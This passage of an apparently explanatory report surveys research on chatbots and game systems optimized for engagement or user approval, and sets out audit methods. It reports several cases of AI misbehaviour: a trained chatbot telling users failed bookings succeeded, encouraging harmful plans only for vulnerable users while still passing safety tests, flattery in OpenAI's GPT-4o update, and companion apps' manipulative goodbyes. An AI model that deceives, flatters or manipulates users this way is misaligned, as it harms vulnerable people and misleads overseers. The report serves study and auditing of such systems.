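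The researchers then collected 50 million partial conversations from the company's app, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies by what the user did next. Under one label, a reply was engaging if the user kept talking. Under another, it was unengaging if the user pressed the button for a different reply. A third label used star ratings. A smaller network, the reward model, learned to predict these labels from the conversation so far. In the app, the chatbot drafted four replies each time, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, changes what the user reads without changing the chatbot itself.

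Under the first label, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, even if it was a kind "sleep well" to someone who had said they were going to bed. A reward model trained on such labels would tend to score gracious goodbyes low and questions that demand an answer high.

The paper's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%, and suggests that the longer conversations led to the higher retention. But the retention figure comes from a test in which conversations grew much less. The table shows the results of that test relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

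| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest increase in retention. Asking for another reply is a sign that a user is displeased, so training the chatbot to avoid such requests may have improved the conversations. The first label, by contrast, rewarded anything that kept a conversation going. The retention figures are relative changes, with margins of about 4.5 percentage points.

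The company assigned users to the versions at random, so the results are good evidence that choosing replies by predicted engagement keeps people on an app. They are weaker evidence of how it does so, because they cover message counts and returning users but not the content of the winning replies. The paper also has placeholders such as "X%" in place of some minor results.

### Training on approval from simulated users

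To learn what such training teaches a chatbot to say, researchers have to read the replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this in simulation, and presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Their reward was a thumbs-up from the user, which measures approval instead of time spent. They built four kinds of conversation:

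- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a harmful temptation, such as drug use or violence, and approves of replies that encourage it.
- **Booking help.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- **Advice on actions.** The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.
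- **Political questions.** The user's wording reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Another AI model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In most of the conversations, the same model also simulated the user's ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers updated the chatbot to make thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

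The chatbot began with almost no harmful behaviour outside the advice conversations, but it learned some within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of smoking, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot did not need to plan far ahead. In therapy conversations, it could win approval by exploiting a weakness the user already had, so it did not need to change what users wanted, the way the recommenders in the previous section did.

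Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users prefer honest advice. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to spot, but the result also held without those hints.

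A hypothetical example shows why training leads a chatbot to treat such a small group differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Honest advice gets approval from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while harmful encouragement gets approval from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Giving everyone honest advice earns 78.8% approval overall, and giving everyone encouragement earns 11.6%. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice earns 80.2%. The gain is only 1.4 points, but approval among ordinary users doesn't fall. A company watching average satisfaction would see a small improvement.

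Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The scores often barely moved, even when the researchers had trained the chatbot entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

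Two safeguards had mixed results. The first added standard safety data, as much as 75% of the training material in some runs. This did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's test scores, making it look safer than it was. The second used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but with filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering may also have failed because the chatbot could still learn from borderline replies that the filter let through.

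When Williams and colleagues asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. But the reasoning could falsely reassure reviewers who read it.

### Gains and harms in competition

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a different kind of pressure, competition between two messages for the same audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on each pair of messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they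 also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

The table gives the results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50%. The last column gives the share of messages, before and after training, that GPT-4o judged harmful.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Harm | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
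| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also rose for both models. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although there was no mention of silicone in the product description.

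El and Zou report relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute rates in their table. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. If they tested one message for each of their 1,024 products or articles, this is a rise from about 17 posts to 49, which is far too large to put down to chance. On the same assumption, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose only from about 9 pitches to 13, which chance could easily explain. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so competition for attention does not always make a model less truthful.

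El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. This confirms that the simulated audience's taste in sales pitches resembled real people's, but El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media.

### A flattering update reaches real users

OpenAI provides the clearest public case of user feedback contributing to such a problem in a major product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

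According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change on its own, so user feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it is unclear how much.

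OpenAI's review before the release failed in much the same way as the tests in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The model did well on the standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Gong advises matchmaking designers to trust their intuition when it conflicts with the retention data, and following that advice would have led OpenAI to a better decision.

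OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. That addresses the failure in its review, but the company did not say it would stop using ratings as a reward. It still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz's characters gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie's to 57%, Replika's to 31%, Character.ai's to 26.5% and Chai's to 13.5%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of these five rates. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative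 replies.

In the most common type, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a human friend might out of politeness. Others were harder to excuse. In these, a character claimed to exist only for the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

The audit can't show why the apps replied this way. A company may have trained its model on engagement, told it in a hidden instruction to keep people talking, or started with a model that had learned from melodramatic fiction. On some apps, users write the characters themselves. Chai's results are also evidence against a simple link between optimizing for engagement and manipulation. Chai had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking, yet its characters were the least manipulative among the five apps, though it may have changed its method by 2025.

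De Freitas and colleagues then tested how real people respond. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, except that the neutral reply was different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

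| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
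| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint that the chatbot had more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other replies. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to reply only out of politeness. A reward based on message count would treat all of these messages as successes. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

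A system rewarded for keeping users for the next ten minutes would gain from any of these replies. If it were rewarded for retention over several months, it would probably drop the pleading and the grabbed arm, which made people want to quit, but training would put little pressure on it to drop the hint, the most effective kind of manipulation. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, yet they were no more likely to say they would leave the app or warn others about it. However, they were rating an imaginary company after a single exchange, and users might tire of the hint if they heard it every night.

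### Manipulation without training on engagement

Today's models can exploit people's weaknesses without any further training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They asked each model which of two options it would recommend, then added a hidden instruction to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

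Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to promote. Twelve used customers' distress or money worries to do this more often than they used statements to the contrary, such as that the customer felt calm. With an open instruction to promote an option, Gemini-3.6-Flash exploited distress 19 percentage points more often and money worries 22 points more often, after allowing for how it behaved without the instruction. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in no more than 2.1% of replies under any version of the instruction, which suggests that giving a capable model a commercial goal does not inevitably lead to such behaviour.

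The results show that a game studio could get manipulative characters by writing one careless sentence in a prompt. They don't show what these models would do to keep a player talking, because the goal here was a sale, the customers were invented and each conversation lasted one turn. Jiang and colleagues also found that it is hard to tell from a transcript who is responsible. When the instruction told the assistant to hide its goal, software trained on replies with open goals could still recognize exploitation well. But its AUC for telling whether a company's instruction was behind the assistant's pushing fell to between 0.53 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

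Researchers can attribute a behaviour to training only if they compare the same model before and after training, with the same instructions. Williams and colleagues made this comparison, as did El and Zou, but it was not possible in the audit of companion apps.

Prompted models can also influence real people. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful, so user ratings would not have revealed the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not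 reliably predict how successfully it manipulates people. Counting manipulative sentences, as the app audit did, is therefore a poor way to measure a chatbot's influence.

People react differently when they learn that a chatbot had a hidden goal. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk for a month with Day, a chatbot whose instructions gave it a goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a studio can't assume players who enjoy talking to a character would approve of its hidden aims.

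### Liking less, wanting more

These experiments mostly cover a single conversation, while companion apps and live games try to keep people for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity associated with humour, claims of emotion and interest in a relationship. They set the warmth directly and did not train the model on engagement.

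The study measured liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, separately from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Signs of wanting increased, however. People with warm versions felt an average of 6 points sadder than those with cold ones when the week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Afterwards, they were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

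The warm versions briefly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. Over the month, they had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), loneliness, or social connection.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The pattern falls short of addiction, because the classification uses only the direction of each person's trend and so includes people whose feelings changed only slightly. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Everyone talked on a fixed schedule, so the trial can't show whether people with warm versions would have chosen to talk longer.

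Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, where warmth has its greatest advantage. A reward for return visits might not correct this bias toward warmth, because attachment could bring people back after the pleasure has faded. In the trial, the moderately warm version was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment. Training for engagement could therefore produce that version rather than the extremely warm one, which people liked less.

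For some people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no support at all. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and asked eight of them to keep diaries for four weeks. Many had turned to chatbots because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden friends. They valued cheap, immediate, nonjudgmental help. Some also described becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of an argument, but they kept using the chatbots despite these worries. Vecchione and colleagues blame designs that reward engagement, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of design from the effect of having no other support.

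### From simulated users to real ones

Both Williams and colleagues and El and Zou trained models on simulated users, who may not be realistic. Such simulations can show that a model will learn to exploit a weakness if users' feedback rewards it, but they can't show how common the weakness is. Williams and colleagues assumed that 2% of users were gameable to test whether the chatbot would learn to identify a small group. The harmful plans that those users approved of came from the researchers' prompts, and real people in distress may react quite differently.

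The milder findings have the strongest support in evidence from real people. OpenAI's update suggests that real users' ratings can favour flattery. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers. Neither confirms that a chatbot trained on real users' engagement would learn to pick out vulnerable people and encourage them to harm themselves. Testing that directly would mean exposing vulnerable people to the harm, and Williams and colleagues give ethics and cost as reasons for not using real users. A company that already trains on its users' feedback could look for such behaviour without a new experiment, by comparing how its model replies to different kinds of users before and after each update.

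## Testing what a trained system has learned

Auditors of a trained system try to find out which aim best predicts its actions and whether those actions harm any players. They can't determine either from engagement figures alone.

Auditors can tell two explanations of a system's behavior apart only in situations where the explanations predict different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call these situations "proxy-distinguishing". They give the example of a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that seeks cheese behaves the same as one that seeks the corner until someone moves the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar result in CoinRun, a game in which the coin sat at the end of every training level. When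 the researchers moved the coin, the software often ran to the end without it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

A system's average reward may not reveal that it has learned the wrong aim. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong aims call for different behavior in only 1% of training situations. A system that pursues the wrong aim in all of those situations lowers its average reward by at most 0.01.

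### An audit in seven steps

1. **List the available actions.** The list should cover everything the system can change, including combinations of messages, prices and timers. A chatbot has too many possible replies to list, so auditors can list types instead. De Freitas and colleagues did this for replies to goodbyes, sorting the manipulative ones into six types.
2. **State rival hypotheses about the learned objective.** The system may lengthen sessions, bring players back, raise spending or produce sessions that players value. It may also repeat one habit regardless of the player. Auditors should write down what each hypothesis predicts before they see any results.
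3. **Build situations where the hypotheses predict different actions.** Ordinary logs may contain very few of these.
4. **Keep a holdout group.** A studio could give 5% of players, chosen at random, a fixed version of the game for several months. Otherwise it can't separate the system's effect from that of a new season or an advertising campaign.
5. **Compare engagement with ratings, regret and complaints.** The studio should put the same questions to both groups, including people who have left. Longer use can itself be a warning sign. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, although this does not show that the message prolonged them.
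6. **Examine subgroups.** Players who are new, young, heavy spenders or active late at night may respond differently from the average player.
7. **Repeat the audit after retraining.** Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request.

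### Three tests that separate the hypotheses

The table shows what three learned objectives would each lead a system to do.

| Situation | Longer sessions | More return visits | Sessions players value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player says they want to stop | Delays them with an offer, a question or a hint | Lets them go, but adds a reason to return, such as a gift that expires tomorrow | Saves their progress and lets them go |
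| A player would enjoy a shorter session | Keeps the session going | Chooses the length that makes a return more likely | Offers an early stopping point |
| Two players differ only in a sign of vulnerability | Pushes the vulnerable player harder if that keeps them playing | Pushes the vulnerable player harder if that brings them back | Pushes neither, and may offer the vulnerable player help |

**A player who wants to stop.** In a game without chat, auditors can treat opening the exit menu as a goodbye. They also need to compare what the system does then with what it does at other moments. One person whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed told a chatbot to stop asking questions and complained that "it still has the last word". The chatbot may have learned to prolong conversations, or it may end every message with a question. Finding that it asks more questions after a goodbye than before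 one would favour the session-length hypothesis, while an equal number would be better explained by a general tendency to ask questions.

One test uses players who would enjoy a shorter session. The studio first finds them by randomly offering stopping points after 20 or 40 minutes and asking for ratings. Suppose two groups both rate the short session 8 out of 10 and the long one 6. In group A, 60% return the next day after a short session and 65% after a long one. In group B, these figures are reversed. A system that has learned to lengthen sessions will choose 40 minutes for both groups, and one that has learned to maximize ratings will choose 20 minutes for both. A system that has learned to maximize return visits will choose 40 minutes for group A and 20 for group B.

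Auditors can test whether a system responds to signs of vulnerability by copying a player's history, adding one such sign, such as a message about losing a job, and giving both versions to the system. No real player has to see the result. If the system offers an expensive bundle for 10% of the original histories and 15% of the altered ones, auditors need about 700 of each to detect the difference reliably. They should also add a detail unrelated to vulnerability to a third copy, because any unusual message might change the offer.

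If the system puts more pressure on the vulnerable version, that is evidence that it has learned to exploit the sign. Less pressure, or an offer of help, is evidence that it protects vulnerable players. Equal treatment is harder to interpret, because the system may detect vulnerability from other signs that the auditors left unchanged, and because the same offer can do more damage to someone who has just lost a job.

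### How an average hides a harmed minority

Suppose a studio asks players to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. A new system lowers the ratings of 2% of players by 3 points and raises everyone else's by 0.1. The average change is

0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.098 − 0.060 = +0.038.

The average goes up even though one player in fifty is much worse off. The table shows the margins of error for a test with equal numbers of players on the old and new systems, assuming individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points.

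| Players on each system | Everyone: change of +0.038 | The harmed 2%: change of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.18 | ±1.24 |
| 10,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.39 |
| 100,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.12 |

With 1,000 or 10,000 players on each system, the studio can't tell whether the average has changed. With 100,000, it can be confident that the average has risen, so it may release the system. A larger sample measures the average more precisely, but the average doesn't show the harm to the 2%. If the studio knows which players belong to that group, it can detect the harm even in the smallest test, which has only 20 of them on each system.

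The studio doesn't need to identify the harmed players perfectly. Suppose it examines the 10% of players who most often play after midnight, and this group happens to include everyone who is harmed. Average satisfaction in the group falls by 0.52 points, which a test with 10,000 players on each system would easily detect.

A studio that checks 50 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms even if the system affected none of them, so it should choose the groups in advance or confirm any finding on new players. If the harmed players leave and don't answer the survey, their harm goes uncounted and the measured gain rises from 0.038 to 0.1.

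Among 100 players, 98 gain a total of 9.8 points under the new system and the other two lose a total of 6. Defending the system because the total gain is larger is a value judgement, since it treats 98 barely noticeable improvements as compensation for two large losses. The studio can make that judgement openly only if it reports the two groups separately.

### What simulated players get wrong

Simulated players cost little to run, and auditors can expose them to treatment that would be wrong to try on people. *PRISM-X* directly tests how well simulated people stand in for real ones. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o played a simulated twin of each person, based on their background and stated values.

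The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost exactly but were poor at predicting individuals' choices. They chose the same favourite as their human twin 32.3% of the time when they held their own conversations and 40.1% when they read the person's real conversations. Guessing would give 25%, and people's own ratings matched their top choice 68.8% of the time. An audit with such users could rank two systems correctly and still miss which players each one harms.

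The order of the models also affected simulated users far more than it affected people. In their own conversations, simulated users chose the first model listed 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Auditors who use simulated players therefore need to shuffle the options.

Flattery also developed differently in real and simulated conversations. When one side of a real conversation became more flattering, the other tended to follow, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. A simulated audit could therefore miss escalating flattery that would occur with a real player. Simulated conversations about emotional wellbeing were also much more alike than real ones, which is a serious weakness when an audit is looking for unusual, vulnerable users. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it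 only a simple role to play, so a better simulator may produce more realistic conversations.

*PRISM-X* also shows why auditors should not rely on one kind of measurement from real people. Behaviour, such as how much someone wrote to each model, matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time. But stated preferences are also biased. People gave higher ratings to models that were more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship, and training on people's preferences strengthened both traits.

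### Benchmarks for manipulative chatbots

Benchmarks, which put the same prompts to many models, are the easiest tests for outsiders to run. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern. On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern being tested, rising to 77% for the pattern called "user retention".

Kran and colleagues define user retention as fostering a sense of friendship, and their prompts deliberately ask for it, so the 77% figure does not mean that the models tried to keep people talking in that share of conversations. In one prompt, a lonely person says they could really use a friend, and a kind reply might count as a dark pattern. The benchmark collects only one reply to each prompt, so it can't show what happens when the person tries to leave. It also leaves out the private instructions that companies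 add to their products, which can matter a great deal. According to Built In, most chatbots tested on a benchmark called HumaneBench behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulative replies.

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to nearly 40 models and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The average rate was about 29% in English, and user retention was the most common pattern, at 75%. The lower average doesn't show that models improved, because the prompts and categories had changed. GPT-4o scored 84% on user retention in DarkBench and 36% on the English prompts in DarkBench+, and updates to the model probably don't explain all of that gap. Liu and colleagues also excluded refusals, so a model got no credit for declining a harmful request.

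*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most current results. It tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, about a third taken directly from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest adapted from real messages. The table shows how often three models released in September 2026 broke the benchmark's design rules. The benchmark also includes longer conversations of two to five turns, which Huang and colleagues keep private so that companies can't train on them.

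| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% | Ranked fifth of 16 models |

Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model, and 19 months later Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate. A newer model can also do worse than an older one on individual rules. Claude-Opus-5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often than Claude-Opus-4.7. A company that tracked only its overall score could miss such a change, and an old audit is a poor guide to how a new release will behave.

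Only one of the nine rules in the results covers "engagement hooks", such as tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. The others cover behaviour such as flattery and claiming to have emotions. Huang and colleagues chose messages that had led earlier models to break the rules, so the percentages do not estimate how often models break them in everyday use. In the longer conversations, each model continued a real exchange between a user and ChatGPT, so the user never reacted to the tested model's replies.

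*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of up to 12 turns. A simulated user grew steadily more attached to the chatbot or dependent on it, while a control version of the same user did not. Two AI judges scored 800 conversations with eight models. They ranked the models in nearly the same order, but in 10 of 24 comparisons they disagreed about whether the user's growing attachment or dependence had significantly raised the model's score. In seven of those 10, they also disagreed about the direction of the effect. One judge gave the lowest score to 52.4% of replies and the other to 8.9%, so a claim about how much worse one model is than another may depend on the judge.

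Human raters can disagree too. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers checked 24 pieces of AI-assisted writing for sycophancy. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They often noticed agreeableness but differed on how much was too much. Narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot acknowledged a user's goodbye, should produce more consistent answers.

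Even with perfectly accurate scoring, a benchmark would measure only what a chatbot says, not its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured that effect separately, against a control group that read information cards. Benchmarks can also miss harm aimed at a few people, as the standard tests did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. They are best used to find behaviour that needs a closer look, and a good score should not be treated as proof that a system is safe.

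### Who can run an audit

A studio is in the best position to carry out all seven steps, because it has the logs, controls the system and can assign players at random. Small studios can do part of the work cheaply. *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups* (2026) reports that they commonly watch people play, record the screen and follow up with surveys or interviews. Watching is also useful when players are too polite to criticize the developer, as long as the observer doesn't help them or ask leading questions.

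The studio also has the most to lose from a bad result. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) analyzes a company's logs, and its first author declares a conflict of interest. As partial remedies, the researchers registered the study and added an analysis of public data that did not depend on the company. They did not share the raw logs because removing names would not fully protect users' identities, so outsiders can't repeat the log analysis.

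A regulator with the power to demand records could ask for the list of actions, the reward, and the holdout results for each subgroup. It should also ask for a way to submit edited player histories to the system, so that it can run the vulnerability test without experimenting on anyone. A report of average satisfaction would not be enough, for the reasons given in the 2% example.

Researchers without a studio's data have several ways to study games, each with a gap:

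- **Recording volunteers.** For *BEACON* (2026), researchers recorded consenting adults' screens, mouse movements and keystrokes in the shooter *Valorant*. Such recordings show what a player saw, but not what the game would have shown someone else.
- **Working with another company.** The researchers behind *Games Are Not Equal* (2025) studied cloud gaming through an internet provider. They could publish only percentages, for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
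- **Reading public reviews.** *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* (2026) uses reviews from the game store Steam. Reviews can reveal complaints, but players can't complain about an adjustment they never notice.
- **Sending in software.** *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested AI agents on the websites of 100 data brokers. The researchers left out of their evaluation any pattern that appeared fewer than 20 times. That is reasonable statistics, but the rare cases may matter most in an audit for targeted manipulation.

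Researchers can also test a character by talking to it as ordinary users would. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI investigator with only chat access identified deliberately planted behaviours in about 35% of attempts, but reliably found the ones that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery and emotional bonding. Outsiders are therefore more likely to catch a character that clings to every player than one that clings only to lonely players.

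### Testing on players who do not know

Players may behave differently if a studio announces exactly what it is testing, which is why Activision kept its matchmaking test secret. Defenders of such tests can also argue that studios change their games all the time, and that trying a change on half the players exposes fewer people than releasing it to everyone. This argument is good when the studio has no reason to think either version is harmful, but it fails when the test is meant to find out whether a suspected harm is real.

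Studies with volunteers show that researchers can obtain consent and still get useful results. The people in *PRISM-X* agreed to take part and received £12 an hour, but did not know which model they were talking to. BEACON's participants can have all their recordings removed later. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments. However, volunteers may differ from ordinary players, and people who know they are in a study may be more alert to manipulation.

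Studying existing records raises fewer problems because it does not change anyone's experience. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* cites a US exemption from ethics review for such research. That reasoning does not extend to a live test, which changes what people experience. Players may not expect researchers to study what they wrote, even if it is public. The researchers who analysed Steam reviews chose not to release the reviews, to protect privacy.

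A studio can reduce the need for risky tests by starting with edited histories and simulated players, then moving to informed volunteers. If the system is already live, the studio can measure its harm by turning it off for a holdout group of players, which puts nobody under more pressure than before. For other live tests, the studio could ask players in advance to agree to experiments in general, without describing each one, then let them leave at any time and explain the test afterwards. It should exclude children and decide beforehand when to stop, for example if satisfaction in any named subgroup falls by half a point.

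## What game studios have debated and what their rules achieved

An audit can show that a system harms some players, but people still have to decide which practices studios should be allowed to use. Developers were arguing about this well before machine learning chose players' offers and opponents. Companies, rating boards and governments have since tried enough rules that the results can be compared.

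### The argument among developers

Jonathan Blow, who designed the puzzle game *Braid*, attacked reward schedules in a 2007 talk in Montreal. In online role-playing games such as *World of Warcraft*, players receive levels and items at carefully spaced intervals. Blow compared some rewards to food, which is good for people, and others to drugs, which only make people want more. He argued that designers use the druglike rewards to keep people doing things that would otherwise bore them.

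The best reply is that rewards often mark real progress. *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006) linked enjoyment to a sense of competence and choice, and a new level can show players that they have improved. Some people also like repetitive work, such as the cleaning in *PowerWash Simulator*. A designer could test Blow's claim on a particular game by removing the rewards and keeping the activity. If most players left, that would support Blow, although they might have left because they missed a record of progress they valued.

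In 2016, Torulf Jernström, who ran the Finnish mobile studio Tribeflame, gave a talk in Helsinki called "Let's Go Whaling" about getting players to spend. He advised studios to secure a small first purchase, because people who have paid once are more likely to pay again. He left the morality of these methods out of the talk. When the recording spread online, critics took it as proof of how free-to-play companies see their customers.

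In Jernström's defence, shops have used such methods for decades, and a studio has to understand them to avoid them. But revenue data doesn't distinguish heavy spenders who can't stop from wealthy enthusiasts, so a team that postpones the moral question will train its software to treat both groups the same way.

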